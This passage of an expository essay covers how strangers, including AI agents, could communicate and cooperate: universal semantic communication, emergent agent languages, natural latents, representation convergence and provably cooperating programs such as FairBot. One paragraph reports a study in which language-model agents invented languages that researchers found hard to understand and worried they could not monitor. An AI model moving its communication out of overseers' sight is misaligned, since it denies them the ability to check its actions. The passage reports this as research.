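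Bob uses these proofs to find a way of talking to Alice. He goes through all possible programs and treats each as an interpreter, a guess about how to put questions to her and read her replies. With each interpreter, he tries to get an interactive proof that the answer to his question is yes, and then a proof that it is no. If either proof succeeds, he accepts that answer and stops. Otherwise he moves on to the next program.

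Alice doesn't need to know that she is taking part in a proof. Working out the best prover's next reply is itself a PSPACE problem, so Bob can rewrite it as a question of the kind that Alice answers. A wrong interpreter wastes time but is very unlikely to mislead him, because a false claim has almost no chance of passing his checks, whether Alice is lying or he has misread her. He gives each interpreter a little time and returns to it later with more, as in Levin's search. He also works on the problem by himself, so he finishes eventually even if Alice is no help.

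### Where misunderstanding costs something

No universal Bob exists for problems outside PSPACE, such as whether a program with unlimited memory ever stops. If an Alice could somehow answer that question, anyone who spoke her language and trusted her could learn the answer too. But every Bob will go wrong with some helpful Alice if he must allow for every language that an efficient dictionary can translate into hers.

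To prove this, Juba and Sudan suppose that no Alice could mislead Bob. We could then solve the problem without an Alice by finding the replies that would end the conversation soonest and seeing what Bob would conclude from them. The conversation is short, so this takes only polynomial memory, and the problem would be in PSPACE. For a problem outside PSPACE, some Alice must therefore lead Bob to a wrong answer.

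That Alice may not be helpful, but we can build a helpful one from her. Suppose the longest question Bob asks her has 500 symbols. The new Alice gives the same misleading replies to questions of up to 500 symbols, and correct answers to any question that starts with 501 zeros. She is helpful to someone who knows about the zeros, but Bob still gets the wrong answer.

So Bob, who may trust Alice but doesn't understand her, can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same ones that a checker can solve who understands the prover but doesn't trust her.

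Sudan's lecture slides *Universal Semantic Communication* (2009) list some criticisms of the theory, including "Who wants to talk to a PSPACE-complete server?" The 2007 paper partly answers this with a less powerful Alice, who can solve only some problems but whose solutions Bob can check. Bob tries one pair of translators at a time, one to put his problems into her language and one to turn her replies into solutions. He keeps a pair as long as it produces enough correct solutions, and moves to the next when it doesn't.

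This version suits the farmer because its solutions are proofs in PA, which a machine can check. The farmer could try pairs of translators until the keeper's replies start to come out as proofs that the checker accepts. Each accepted proof would be sound even if the translators had garbled what the keeper meant.

Juba and Sudan also suggest a message for recipients who can't reply. The sender first transmits a program that stretches a short string, the seed, into a long one that looks random. The sender then transmits the long string, followed by a record of how the program computed it from the seed. Until the record arrives, the recipient can't find a much shorter description of the long string. Once it arrives, the recipient can compress the whole message to roughly the length of the program and the seed. Random noise could not be compressed like this, and a simple repeating signal would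 have been easy to compress from the start. The recipient could conclude that the sender had set a hard puzzle and knew the answer, but wouldn't have learned any vocabulary.

### The price of trying everything

Bob's method is too slow to be practical. Juba and Sudan describe a version whose running time is at most proportional to 2^(4l), where l is the length in bits of the shortest interpreter that works with Alice. For an interpreter of 40 bits, the length of five typed characters, that factor is 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. Even if Bob could test each of the 2⁴⁰ strings of that length in a thousandth of a second, he would need about 35 years, and each extra bit would double the time. A useful interpreter would probably have thousands of bits.

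No cleverer method can avoid this in general. Suppose that Alice answers only questions that begin with a secret password of k bits. She is helpful, because someone who knows the password can talk to her, and the password adds only k bits to the interpreter. But Bob learns from her silence only that his last guess was wrong, so he may have to try all 2ᵏ passwords (unless he could solve every PSPACE problem quickly by himself, which hardly anyone believes). The modest Alice can shut Bob out similarly by encrypting her replies, because he would then have to break the encryption to find the right translators.

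### Swapped words

Bob can succeed without understanding Alice. Juba and Sudan imagine that Alice says "left" for right and "clockwise" for anticlockwise, and swaps all related words in the same way. If nothing outside the conversation shows them which side is which, she and Bob can talk indefinitely and everything will make sense to both. Juba and Sudan therefore count a conversation as successful if no participant could distinguish it from a successful one.

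Mathematics has swaps like this too. The number −1 has two square roots, i and −i, and if we swap them everywhere, every true equation stays true. The keeper's i could be the farmer's −i, and they couldn't discover this from any proof they exchanged. We can't rearrange the counting numbers this way, because 0 is the only one with no number before it, 1 is the only one that comes right after 0, and so on.

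Sudan argues that Bob hasn't formally learned Alice's language but has functionally learned it, because otherwise he couldn't solve such hard problems with her help. If Bob can't tell two readings of a message apart, they are equally useful to him. This functional understanding may be enough for agents who want checkable proofs about numbers.

### Knowing when it has worked

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extends the theory from computation to goals of any kind. A user talks to a server, and an imaginary referee decides from the state of the world whether the user has succeeded. The user needs some way to sense progress. For example, a computer can print a page on an unfamiliar printer by trying one format after another until one works, provided it can tell whether the page came out right.

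Juba's *Compatibility among Diversity* sets out two conditions for a test that tells a user whether it has succeeded. The test is safe if it signals success only when the user has reached the goal. It is viable if, with every server in a given set, the user can act in some way that makes the test signal success. Each condition is easy to meet alone, since a test that always signals success is viable and one that never does is safe. For goals that the user can finish, a strategy that works with every server in the set exists if and only if some test is both safe and viable for that set. For goals without an end, such as keeping a network running, a suitable test is enough but not always necessary. Success at these goals allows a finite number of failures, so the user might get everything right from some point on without ever knowing it.

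Juba also reports that a test that is safe with every helpful server is safe with every server, including those designed to deceive. An agent that wants to cope with all possible languages must therefore be as careful as one dealing with a liar.

The farmer can see whether water arrives on the agreed day, so he or she could try different ways of asking for it. Watching the gates is not a safe way to test whether they could ever both open, but using a proof checker is. With a checker, mistakes also do little harm. Trial and error works in this theory because a helpful server stays helpful regardless of what it was told before. A printer that gets the wrong format wastes a sheet of paper, but a misread request to a reservoir could flood the farm.

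Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, suggest that language is no barrier because every reasonable goal has a version that the user can check. For example, a computer using a printer may want one that will print anything correctly, but it can settle for checking the current page. Replacing what the user wants with what the user can observe makes the claim easier to defend. But agents may also reasonably want to mean the same thing by "left", and they can't check that from the messages alone.

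Goldreich and colleagues don't recommend that anyone implement their solutions, which they present as proofs that success is possible in principle.

### Making better guesses

Real servers seldom require random passwords. PostScript printers expect a file to begin with "%!PS-Adobe", which is in effect an 80-bit password, but anyone who has seen such files will try it early. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2011) uses this example to explain how communication could be fast. Trying short interpreters first isn't enough, because an interpreter that is short for the user may be long for the server's designer. The constant by which program lengths can differ between two universal machines causes the same problem here.

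They describe each side by its beliefs instead. The server's designer expects certain kinds of user with certain probabilities, and the user draws interpreters at random according to their own guess about what the server expects. The agreement between the two is the sum of the smaller probabilities, as in this example:

| Notation | Keeper's expectation | Farmer's guess | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
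| A | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| all others | 0% | 80% | 0% |

The agreement is 20%. If the keeper can handle both A and B, the farmer will draw one of them about once in five attempts, however long the interpreters are. In general, the user's time is at most a polynomial in 1 divided by the agreement, multiplied by a term for how quickly the server handles the users it expects. A user who can't decide between two theories about the server can draw from each half the time, which increases the time needed by only a constant factor.

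The problem then becomes whether strangers' beliefs would agree, and Juba and Sudan admit that guessing well seems as hard as finding the natural restrictions on language. If Minsky was right that simple searches soon lead to counting, the farmer has a reason to first try interpreters that read the keeper's strings as statements about numbers.

A server could also make agreement easier by catering to many kinds of user. Juba and Sudan prove that one server can efficiently help exponentially many kinds, but in their construction each user first describes the problem it wants solved "in some fixed universal language", so the two sides already share a language. Juba later conceded that nobody knew how to design servers that cater to natural families of users for goals of any difficulty.

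More informative feedback would also reduce the time needed. Finding a number between 1 and a trillion can take a trillion guesses if the only feedback is "right" or "wrong", but 40 are enough if the feedback includes "too high" or "too low". Juba mentions an example from his work with Vempala in which somewhat richer feedback saves an exponential amount of time. A proof checker that reports which line failed might help the farmer in the same way.

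The search is also shorter if the two sides already have something in common. Juba considers a device on a network whose message format changes. If a short program can convert the old format to the new one, the device only has to search for that program. Strangers have no old format to start from, so they can't shorten the search this way.

### Languages that artificial agents invent

People who try to decipher an unknown language usually assume that its rules stay the same throughout a message. In the University of Oxford's *What extraterrestrial and AI communication could share in common*, a doctoral student in computer science questions this assumption by describing "self-modifying communication", in which messages change the rules for reading later ones. Under one invented rule, repeating a word, as in "I like like", prompts the recipient to fill in what the sender probably meant. Both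 sides then update the model they use for the next prediction. The conversation might look like noise to an outsider.

This is a proposal, not an experiment, and the student points out that after one error, the recipient misreads everything that depends on it. That would be a serious problem for signals sent across interstellar space. Juba and Sudan's Bob could cope with some languages of this kind, because an interpreter can be any program, including one that changes its own rules. But Alice counts as helpful only if there is a way to recover from any earlier mistake.

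The student also notes that agents in simulations tend to settle on stable conventions. In the referential game, a common set-up, a speaker sees an object and sends a string of symbols, and a listener tries to pick out the object from several others. The symbols mean nothing at first, but both agents get a reward when the listener chooses correctly, and over many rounds they adjust until the symbols work. The reward plays the same role for them as sensing does for Bob. But the researchers choose the reward and train the two agents together, so the agents are not really strangers.

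In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to decipher languages from such games without translated examples. They used a machine translation technique that learns from separate collections of text in two languages. They report that it can translate the agents' messages into human language, and that it works better when the agents have more varied things to describe. Messages from harder games with less varied objects were more difficult to interpret, though the method could still be used on them.

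In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents built from large language models had to respond to an emergency. Each agent knew only part of the situation and could send only a limited amount of text. Some of the more capable models created languages distinct from English, with rules for forming new words and sentences. Their success also depended partly on conditions such as having a chance to hold a postmortem. New agents could learn these languages, and in some cases so could models too weak to invent one. The researchers found the languages so hard to understand that they worried about whether people could monitor such agents. However, all the models had already learned human languages, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have built a language from nothing.

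In most of this research, agents develop their own language. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) contrasts this with a problem that Cope and McBurney formulated, in which a newcomer has to learn a community's existing language. The farmer's problem is closer to the newcomer's, except that the keeper is also trying to learn the farmer's language.

An older method shows that a translator benefits from seeing more than the messages. *Translating Neuralese* (2017) pairs agents' messages, which are lists of numbers, with English phrases that people use in similar situations. If agents in a driving game send a certain message mostly when they are about to turn left, and people playing the same game tend to say "turning left" at that point, the method would match the two. It can fail if the agents play so differently from people that no English phrase fits. But it would catch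 a translation that swapped "left" and "right", because the translator has a record of which way each speaker turned.

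## Does a formal language reach the physical world?

A translator who can see which way each speaker turns has evidence that the messages don't contain. The keeper and the farmer would need that kind of evidence even if they already shared a language, because their deal is about actual water and grain, and a proof is only about a description of them.

Suppose their description of the reservoir has three axioms: it starts with 2,400 units of water, the program releases 24 units a day, and each day's store is the previous day's store minus the release. Any proof checker will confirm that these axioms imply the water lasts 100 days. But if the reservoir also leaks 1 unit a day, the water runs out after 96 days. The proof is still valid, but the third axiom is false of this reservoir, which the checker can't detect.

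This is the practical form of the objection from empirical grounding. Logic can show what follows from a description of the world, but not which description is right, and deals about territory, energy or conduct depend on both. Adding axioms about the clay under the reservoir doesn't solve this, because logic alone can't show that those axioms are true.

The farmer can measure the water every evening and will reject the third axiom if the store falls by 25. But summer heat might crack the clay on day 60. The farmer has to judge how likely that is, and the earlier records alone aren't enough to decide it.

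### Proofs inherit their assumptions

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) raises this problem for agents that act only on proofs, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which replaces its own program only after proving that the new one will earn more reward on average. That average depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities it gives to possible environments before it has observed anything. Observations change these probabilities by amounts that depend on the prior. Even a correlation between past actions and observations depends on the agent's memory, which can become corrupted. Hibbard concludes that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Proofs in pure mathematics, such as those in Peano arithmetic, don't depend on observations in this way.

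He is right that a proof can't make its premises more certain, but its conclusion is at least as certain as the premises taken together. If the farmer is 95% sure that all three axioms are true, the farmer can be at least 95% sure that the water will last 100 days. The proof also shows what the farmer needs to measure. Priors often matter less as evidence accumulates, but a bad prior can stop an agent from ever collecting the evidence it needs, as happened with the AIXI agent that planted only barley.

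Hibbard also suggests a way around Gödel's theorems. He cites an estimate that the universe can hold no more than about 10¹²⁴ bits of information over the next trillion years, so agents only need to reason about a finite number of possible states. A statement such as "every gate is shut" then means "gate 1 is shut and gate 2 is shut", and so on to the end of the list. A long enough calculation can therefore determine whether any statement about the model is true, but the farmer still would not learn about the leak from the model.

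### Days and hours

Two agents can also accept true axioms but misunderstand each other because they divide the world into different variables. Suppose there is no leak, and both agents have checked the proof that the water lasts 100 days. The keeper's model includes only the total amount released each day. The farmer thinks in hours, because the seedlings need about 1 unit an hour and wash away if more than 5 arrive in an hour. The keeper opens the gate for an hour at dawn and releases the day's 24 units. The seedlings wash away on the first morning, even though every line of the proof is true.

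Further proofs about daily totals wouldn't have helped, because we can't work out the hourly flows from a day's total. We can get the total by adding up the 24 hourly flows, so the farmer can express anything in the keeper's model, but the keeper can't express what matters most to the farmer.

Other differences are harmless because one agent's variables determine the other's. For example, if the keeper recorded the water in an upper and a lower basin, and the farmer recorded the total and the difference, each could calculate the other's numbers.

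### Would aliens have our physics?

Particle physicist Daniel Whiteson and cartoonist Andy Warner argue in their book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025) that other intelligent beings might describe the universe in ways we would struggle to recognise. In a New Scientist article that SoylentNews reposted, Whiteson points out that physicists never describe the universe in full. When they predict a comet's path, they have to decide whether to include the ice it loses and the tumbling caused by its irregular shape, and alien physicists might make different choices.

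He also imagines aliens who land near Paris and refuse to share their technology because of something that will happen in 74 years. They experience time as a complete structure, whereas we use physics to work out the future from the present. Whiteson and Warner go further in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, asking whether aliens with advanced technology would do science at all.

The comet is a weak example of divergence, because two good models of it have to predict nearly the same path. Physics that treats time as a whole would also be fairly familiar, because human physicists already use it when they calculate a planet's orbit with the principle of least action. They fix where the planet starts and ends, then look for the path between those points that satisfies a condition on the whole journey. They get the same orbit when they work forward from one moment to the next. But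 aliens who do no science would be a real problem, since they might have nothing to translate.

In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), Hartry Field restated Newton's theory of gravitation without referring to numbers. Instead of distances in metres, he used relations between points, such as "b lies between a and c" and "a is as far from b as c is from d". He replaced the numbers for mass and the strength of gravity with similar comparisons. He then showed that we can assign coordinates to the points in a way that turns his laws into the usual equations. He concluded that numbers are a convenient shortcut that physics could do without.

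So an alien could understand gravity without ever having written an equation. But Field's method of assigning coordinates also translates between the two theories, and his theory contains more arithmetic than it seems to. Equally spaced points along a line behave like the counting numbers, so anyone who could state the theory could also state arithmetic in terms of points. Stewart Shapiro used this in 1983 to show that Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply to Field's physics.

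The debate about why mathematics works so well in physics gives another reason to doubt convergence. Eugene Wigner called its effectiveness "unreasonable" in 1960. He noted, for example, that Newton could check his law of gravitation only to within about 4%, but it proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. The mathematician Richard Hamming replied in 1980 that people see what they look for and choose mathematics to fit the problem. For example, they used vectors when single numbers couldn't describe forces. He added that science answers comparatively few of our questions. The engineer Derek Abbott developed the reply in 2013, pointing out that the neat equations for large transistors gave way to messy computer models as transistors shrank.

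If Hamming and Abbott are right, aliens who worked on different problems might have different mathematics. But selection explains only why physicists kept a law that fitted to within 4%, not why the same law also fitted measurements tens of thousands of times more precise. The simplest explanation is that the law describes something that existed before anyone chose the law.

Many scientists think that living in the same world would give us much more in common than that. AP's *Neil deGrasse Tyson takes on aliens and how we should greet them* (2026) reports that Tyson, an astrophysicist, expects us to communicate with aliens through the speed of light, the laws of motion and relativity. He thinks they might also recognise the layout of the periodic table. The table is a good candidate for common ground because elements differ by whole numbers of protons, and any chemist could discover that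 their properties recur. But as Quine emphasised, two theories can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. Agents can use observations to correct their predictions, but it takes a further argument to show that the world also constrains their concepts.

### Concepts that translate

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives such an argument for some concepts. Wentworth and Lorell start from the fact that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have narrowed down what the word could mean before they hear it. They wanted to know when one agent can be sure that another shares its concepts in some form.

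They study latent variables, quantities that an agent uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. Somebody picks a coin and tosses it 1,000 times, then tosses the same coin another 1,000 times. The coin's bias is a latent variable that meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the bias, the first batch of tosses doesn't help us predict the second.
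- **Redundancy:** either batch is enough to tell us the bias. (The chance that a 30% coin lands heads in more than half of 1,000 tosses is less than 1 in 10³⁰.)

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose the farmer's concept is a natural latent. Suppose also that the keeper makes the same predictions about the two batches and has some concept that mediates between the batches. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the keeper's concept then determines the farmer's.

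We can see why by fixing a value of the keeper's concept. The two batches are then independent of each other. But we can calculate the farmer's concept from either batch, and the two results always agree. Independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so each value of the keeper's concept allows only one value of the farmer's.

The keeper's concept might be very clumsy. For example, the keeper could remember every toss in the first batch, which is enough to work out the bias. The farmer's concept has to be redundant because, if it depended on something the first batch didn't reveal, a keeper who remembered only that batch couldn't reconstruct it. When both agents' concepts are natural latents, each concept determines the other, so the agents can translate in both directions.

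The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. In their example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. One concept is the bias, and the other is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first 1,000 tosses. The next 1,000 tosses nearly always have the same majority, so seeing them leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority on average. The majority can't be translated back into the bias, because "mostly heads" fits a bias of 60% as well as one of 90%.

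The reservoir's water level is probably a natural latent. Gauges at opposite ends show nearly the same level, and the ripples at one end have little to do with those at the other. The theorem doesn't cover the hourly flow that mattered to the farmer, because it assumes that both agents make the same predictions, and the keeper's model makes no hourly predictions. It also assumes that the agents divide their observations into the same parts and that each has a concept that fully explains how the parts are related.

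Sometimes no natural latent exists. If rainfall in one valley is only a rough guide to rainfall in the next, neither valley's records determine anything useful about the other's, so no useful concept is redundant. Even when a translation exists, the agents still have to work out which word stands for which latent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, since any other variable that mediates contains at least as much information. This is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

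### What trained models have in common

Researchers can look for common concepts in neural networks, which turn each input into a list of numbers called a representation. Inputs that a network treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same statistical model of reality.

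"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared models trained on pictures with models trained on text, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, it found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar, and the ten captions that a language model treated as most similar to that picture's caption, then counted how many of the ten matched. The score is the average fraction that matched, which would be about 0.01 by chance. Better language models tended to score higher, but the highest score was only 0.16. In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks also resembled each other more.

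Huh and colleagues think that few representations work well for many tasks, that larger models are more likely to find the best one, and that networks tend towards simple solutions. They also argue mathematically that in an idealised world, where pictures and sentences both fully record every event, the two kinds of data would contain the same pattern of which events tend to occur together. Networks that learned this pattern would end up with matching representations. Real data doesn't meet this condition, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech."

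Later tests have found less agreement on details. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that with only 1,024 pictures, the ten most similar to any one of them may not be very similar. When they searched among 15 million pictures, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a photo of a car, a vision model might find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same make. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. Agreement also remained stable when they compared the most similar 1% of the collection instead of the top ten. The models therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. The strongest recent language models scored no higher than the older trend would have predicted for much weaker ones, at least when strength was measured by tests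 of reasoning and knowledge.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) partly restores the trend. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions but 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 when a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the poor quality of the Wikipedia captions probably hid some of the agreement. With the detailed descriptions, the best pairings of a language model with a vision model scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But these tests again used 1,024 pictures at a time, so they don't answer the objection about details.

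Size can also make networks look more alike than they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that longer lists of numbers raise some similarity scores even for unrelated representations. Having more layers also raises scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all the layers. Gröger and colleagues measured these effects by shuffling the captions, then corrected for them. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on the ten most similar items. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are close together but not on how far apart they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction can remove the trend in overall similarity when researchers apply it to the best match among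 the layers, so it remains unclear whether overall similarity rises with language ability.

Even complete agreement wouldn't show that the models were right. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates four claims: that representations have a common structure, that this structure is growing, that it is accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. The similarity scores are evidence only for the first two. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that we need a test of what a representation is about before we can treat convergence as evidence of a single underlying reality.

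### Same data, no logic

These models are also poor stand-ins for agents who have never met. They learned from pictures people took, mostly of things people care about, and from text written by other people with the same senses. Koepke and colleagues say agreement on broad categories is "expected from overlapping internet data". Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often want their systems to resemble people and choose designs that suit the available hardware.

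A better test would use data that people hadn't selected. For example, researchers could place different instruments in different environments, train a separate model on the readings from each, and see whether the models still converged. Convergence would be much stronger evidence about the keeper and the farmer.

Similar representations also aren't a formal language. "The upper gate is open" and "the upper gate is shut" are about the same thing, so two models might both represent them as very similar. We couldn't tell from this similarity that the sentences contradict each other, or what follows from either. A formal language has exact rules for contradiction and inference, and one wrong symbol can invalidate a proof.

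The results on mathematics suggest that a language model's mathematical ability is separate from how similar its representations are to a vision model's. Huh and colleagues found that language models with more similar representations also did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports no significant correlation between this similarity and GSM8K scores, even with detailed descriptions, compared with a correlation of 0.73 for a test of science questions.

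Similar representations could still help the farmer guess which of the keeper's symbols stands for the upper gate. But to protect the seedlings, the farmer would also need to tell the keeper that no more than 5 units may arrive in any hour. That requires a language with "every" and "not", as well as a word for "hour".

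## What can agents do by proving things about each other?

Suppose the keeper and the farmer have found words for gates and hours and can read each other's programs. Each now leaves their side of the deal to a program. The keeper's program can release the season's water or hold it back, and the farmer's program can ship the promised grain or keep it. Both programs act once, at the same moment, and their owners can't intervene. In this table, the keeper's payoff comes first:

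| | Farmer's program ships the grain | Farmer's program keeps the grain |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper's program releases the water | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Keeper's program holds the water | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the farmer's program does, the keeper gets 1 more by holding the water (3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1). The farmer likewise gets 1 more by keeping the grain. If both do this, they each get 0 when they could each have had 2. Game theorists call this the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Here, cooperating means releasing the water or shipping the grain, and defecting means holding the water or keeping the grain.

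The argument for defecting assumes that the keeper's choice has no effect on what the farmer's program does. This is no longer true if each program receives the other's code before it acts, because the farmer's program can then respond to the code the keeper chose. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither owner would gain by submitting a different one.

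### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code matches its own character for character, and otherwise defects. J.V. Howard had already described such a program in 1988. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. CliqueBot can make the comparison because a program can contain a full description of its own code, much as Gödel's sentence G refers to itself.

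If the keeper and the farmer both submit CliqueBot, they get 2 each. If the farmer submits anything else, the keeper's CliqueBot defects and the farmer gets at most 0. Neither can gain by switching, so this is a program equilibrium. Nobody has to prove anything, and neither program has to work out what the other's code does.

But two CliqueBots defect against each other if one has an extra space, or if their programmers encoded programs as numbers in different ways. To cooperate, they need not only a shared language but also identical text. A translator wouldn't help, since CliqueBot compares only the text, not its meaning. Strangers who each thought of CliqueBot would almost certainly write it differently and get 0.

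The farmer and the keeper could each add a list of other programs to cooperate with. But adding an entry to the farmer's list changes the farmer's code, so the keeper's list has to be updated to match. They would have to draw up the lists together, and the lists would still leave out any suitable program that neither had thought of.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could decide whether another program was worth cooperating with. Their FairBot cooperates if there is a proof in PA that the other program will cooperate with FairBot, and otherwise defects. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because the proof is easy. Assuming that what PA proves about programs is true, there is no proof that DefectBot, a program that always defects, will cooperate, so FairBot defects against it. For the same reason, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects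 against it, so its owner never gets −1.

It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they play each other. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so each proof seems to depend on the other. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of this question. About 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

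In fact the programs cooperate. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any theory T that contains enough arithmetic, such as PA, and any statement P:

> If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

Löb's theorem implies that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for statements P that it also proves, even though a proof is supposed to guarantee that its conclusion is true. If P is a contradiction, "if T proves P, then P" amounts to Con(T), so T can prove Con(T) only if T is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

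We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P", and let U be T with "not P" as an extra axiom. Since "not P" is an axiom of U, U proves that T does not prove P. But if T doesn't prove P, we can add "not P" to T without causing a contradiction. U can prove this too, so U proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, U is therefore inconsistent. This means that "not P" contradicts the axioms of T, so T proves P.

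Barasz and colleagues use Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate, a result they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. Let K be the statement that the keeper's FairBot cooperates, and F the statement that the farmer's does.

1. PA proves "if PA proves F, then K", because the keeper's code makes it cooperate if there is a proof of F.
2. PA proves "if PA proves K, then F", because the farmer's code works the same way.
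3. Putting these together, PA proves "if PA proves K and PA proves F, then K and F".
4. Anyone who has a proof of "K and F" can get a proof of each half from it, and PA can verify this. So PA proves "if PA proves 'K and F', then K and F".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "K and F".

Both programs therefore find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate. Löb's theorem applies because of the same circularity that seemed to prevent cooperation. The argument uses only what the two programs do, so they can have different code and even be written in different programming languages. Mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, since an owner who switches to a program that defects against FairBot will get 0.

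The outcome depends on which proof the programs search for. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect. When two CUPODs meet, they both defect, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than FairBot. The proof is the same argument with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped.

### FairBots with different axioms

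The keeper's FairBot might look for proofs in a theory S while the farmer's looks for them in a different theory T. Barasz and colleagues remark that the two still cooperate if S and T both include a common theory that Löb's theorem applies to and that can verify that S and T include it. Cooperation also follows directly from a fact about Σ₁ sentences.

K is a Σ₁ sentence, because we can confirm that the keeper's program cooperates by running it until it finds its proof. Any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic proves every true Σ₁ sentence, by going through the steps of the computation. Suppose that S can show this about T. Then S can also prove each step of the following argument:

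1. Suppose S proves F.
2. Then the keeper's program finds the proof and cooperates, so K is true.
3. Since K is a true Σ₁ sentence, T proves K.
4. Then the farmer's program finds that proof and cooperates, so F is true.

So S proves "if S proves F, then F", and by Löb's theorem S proves F. The keeper's program finds this proof and cooperates. T then proves that the keeper's program cooperates, so the farmer's program cooperates too.

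S only has to prove that T includes a few basic facts of arithmetic. S doesn't have to include T's axioms or prove them consistent. The keeper could therefore use ZFC with the continuum hypothesis while the farmer used intuitionistic arithmetic, and their FairBots would still cooperate. Barasz and colleagues give an example in which two FairBots cooperate even though their theories contradict each other. One uses PA with Con(PA) added, and the other uses PA with the negation of Con(PA) added.

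A FairBot with false axioms isn't safe with every program, though. For example, a program might cooperate only if PA proves a contradiction. The FairBot that uses the denial of Con(PA) can prove that this program will cooperate, so it cooperates and its owner gets −1. Proofs that the gates will eventually open have the same weakness.

The problem disappears if the other program always stops and gives an answer. The record of its run would then contradict any false proof about what it does, so the FairBot's theory only has to be consistent, as with proofs that the gates never both open.

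### PrudentBot and stronger theories

FairBot gets 2 against a program that always cooperates, when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, because many things that help us would do so whatever we did. Their example is a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but doesn't, and nobody thinks they should help it spread in return by infecting their friends.

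They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if both of these proofs exist:

- a proof in PA that the other program will cooperate with PrudentBot
- a proof in PA with Con(PA) added that the other program will defect against DefectBot

The second condition rules out programs that cooperate with everyone. It needs the extra axiom because PA alone can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot exactly when PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to Con(PA), which PA can't prove if it is consistent.

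With the extra axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and it defects against programs that always cooperate. Like FairBot, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

But PrudentBot depends on the other side's theory in a way FairBot doesn't. Suppose the farmer submits PrudentBot and the keeper submits a FairBot that uses ZFC. Barasz and colleagues don't discuss this case, but we can work it out with their methods.

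The keeper's FairBot defects against DefectBot only if ZFC is consistent, so PrudentBot's second condition holds only if PA with Con(PA) proves Con(ZFC). But ZFC proves Con(PA) and all of PA's axioms, so ZFC would then prove Con(ZFC) too. It can't do that if it is consistent, so the farmer's PrudentBot defects.

The keeper's FairBot defects too. It would cooperate only if ZFC proved that PrudentBot cooperates. ZFC would then also prove that PrudentBot's second condition holds, which means that PA with Con(PA) proves Con(ZFC). But ZFC proves that everything PA with Con(PA) proves is true of the counting numbers, so it would prove Con(ZFC), which we have just ruled out. Assuming ZFC is consistent, the keeper and the farmer get 0 each, although either program would have cooperated with a copy of itself.

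This problem doesn't arise if the farmer has the stronger theory. A PrudentBot that uses ZFC can prove Con(PA), so it cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA. The relative strength of the theories decides whether these two agents cooperate, though it made no difference to a pair of FairBots.

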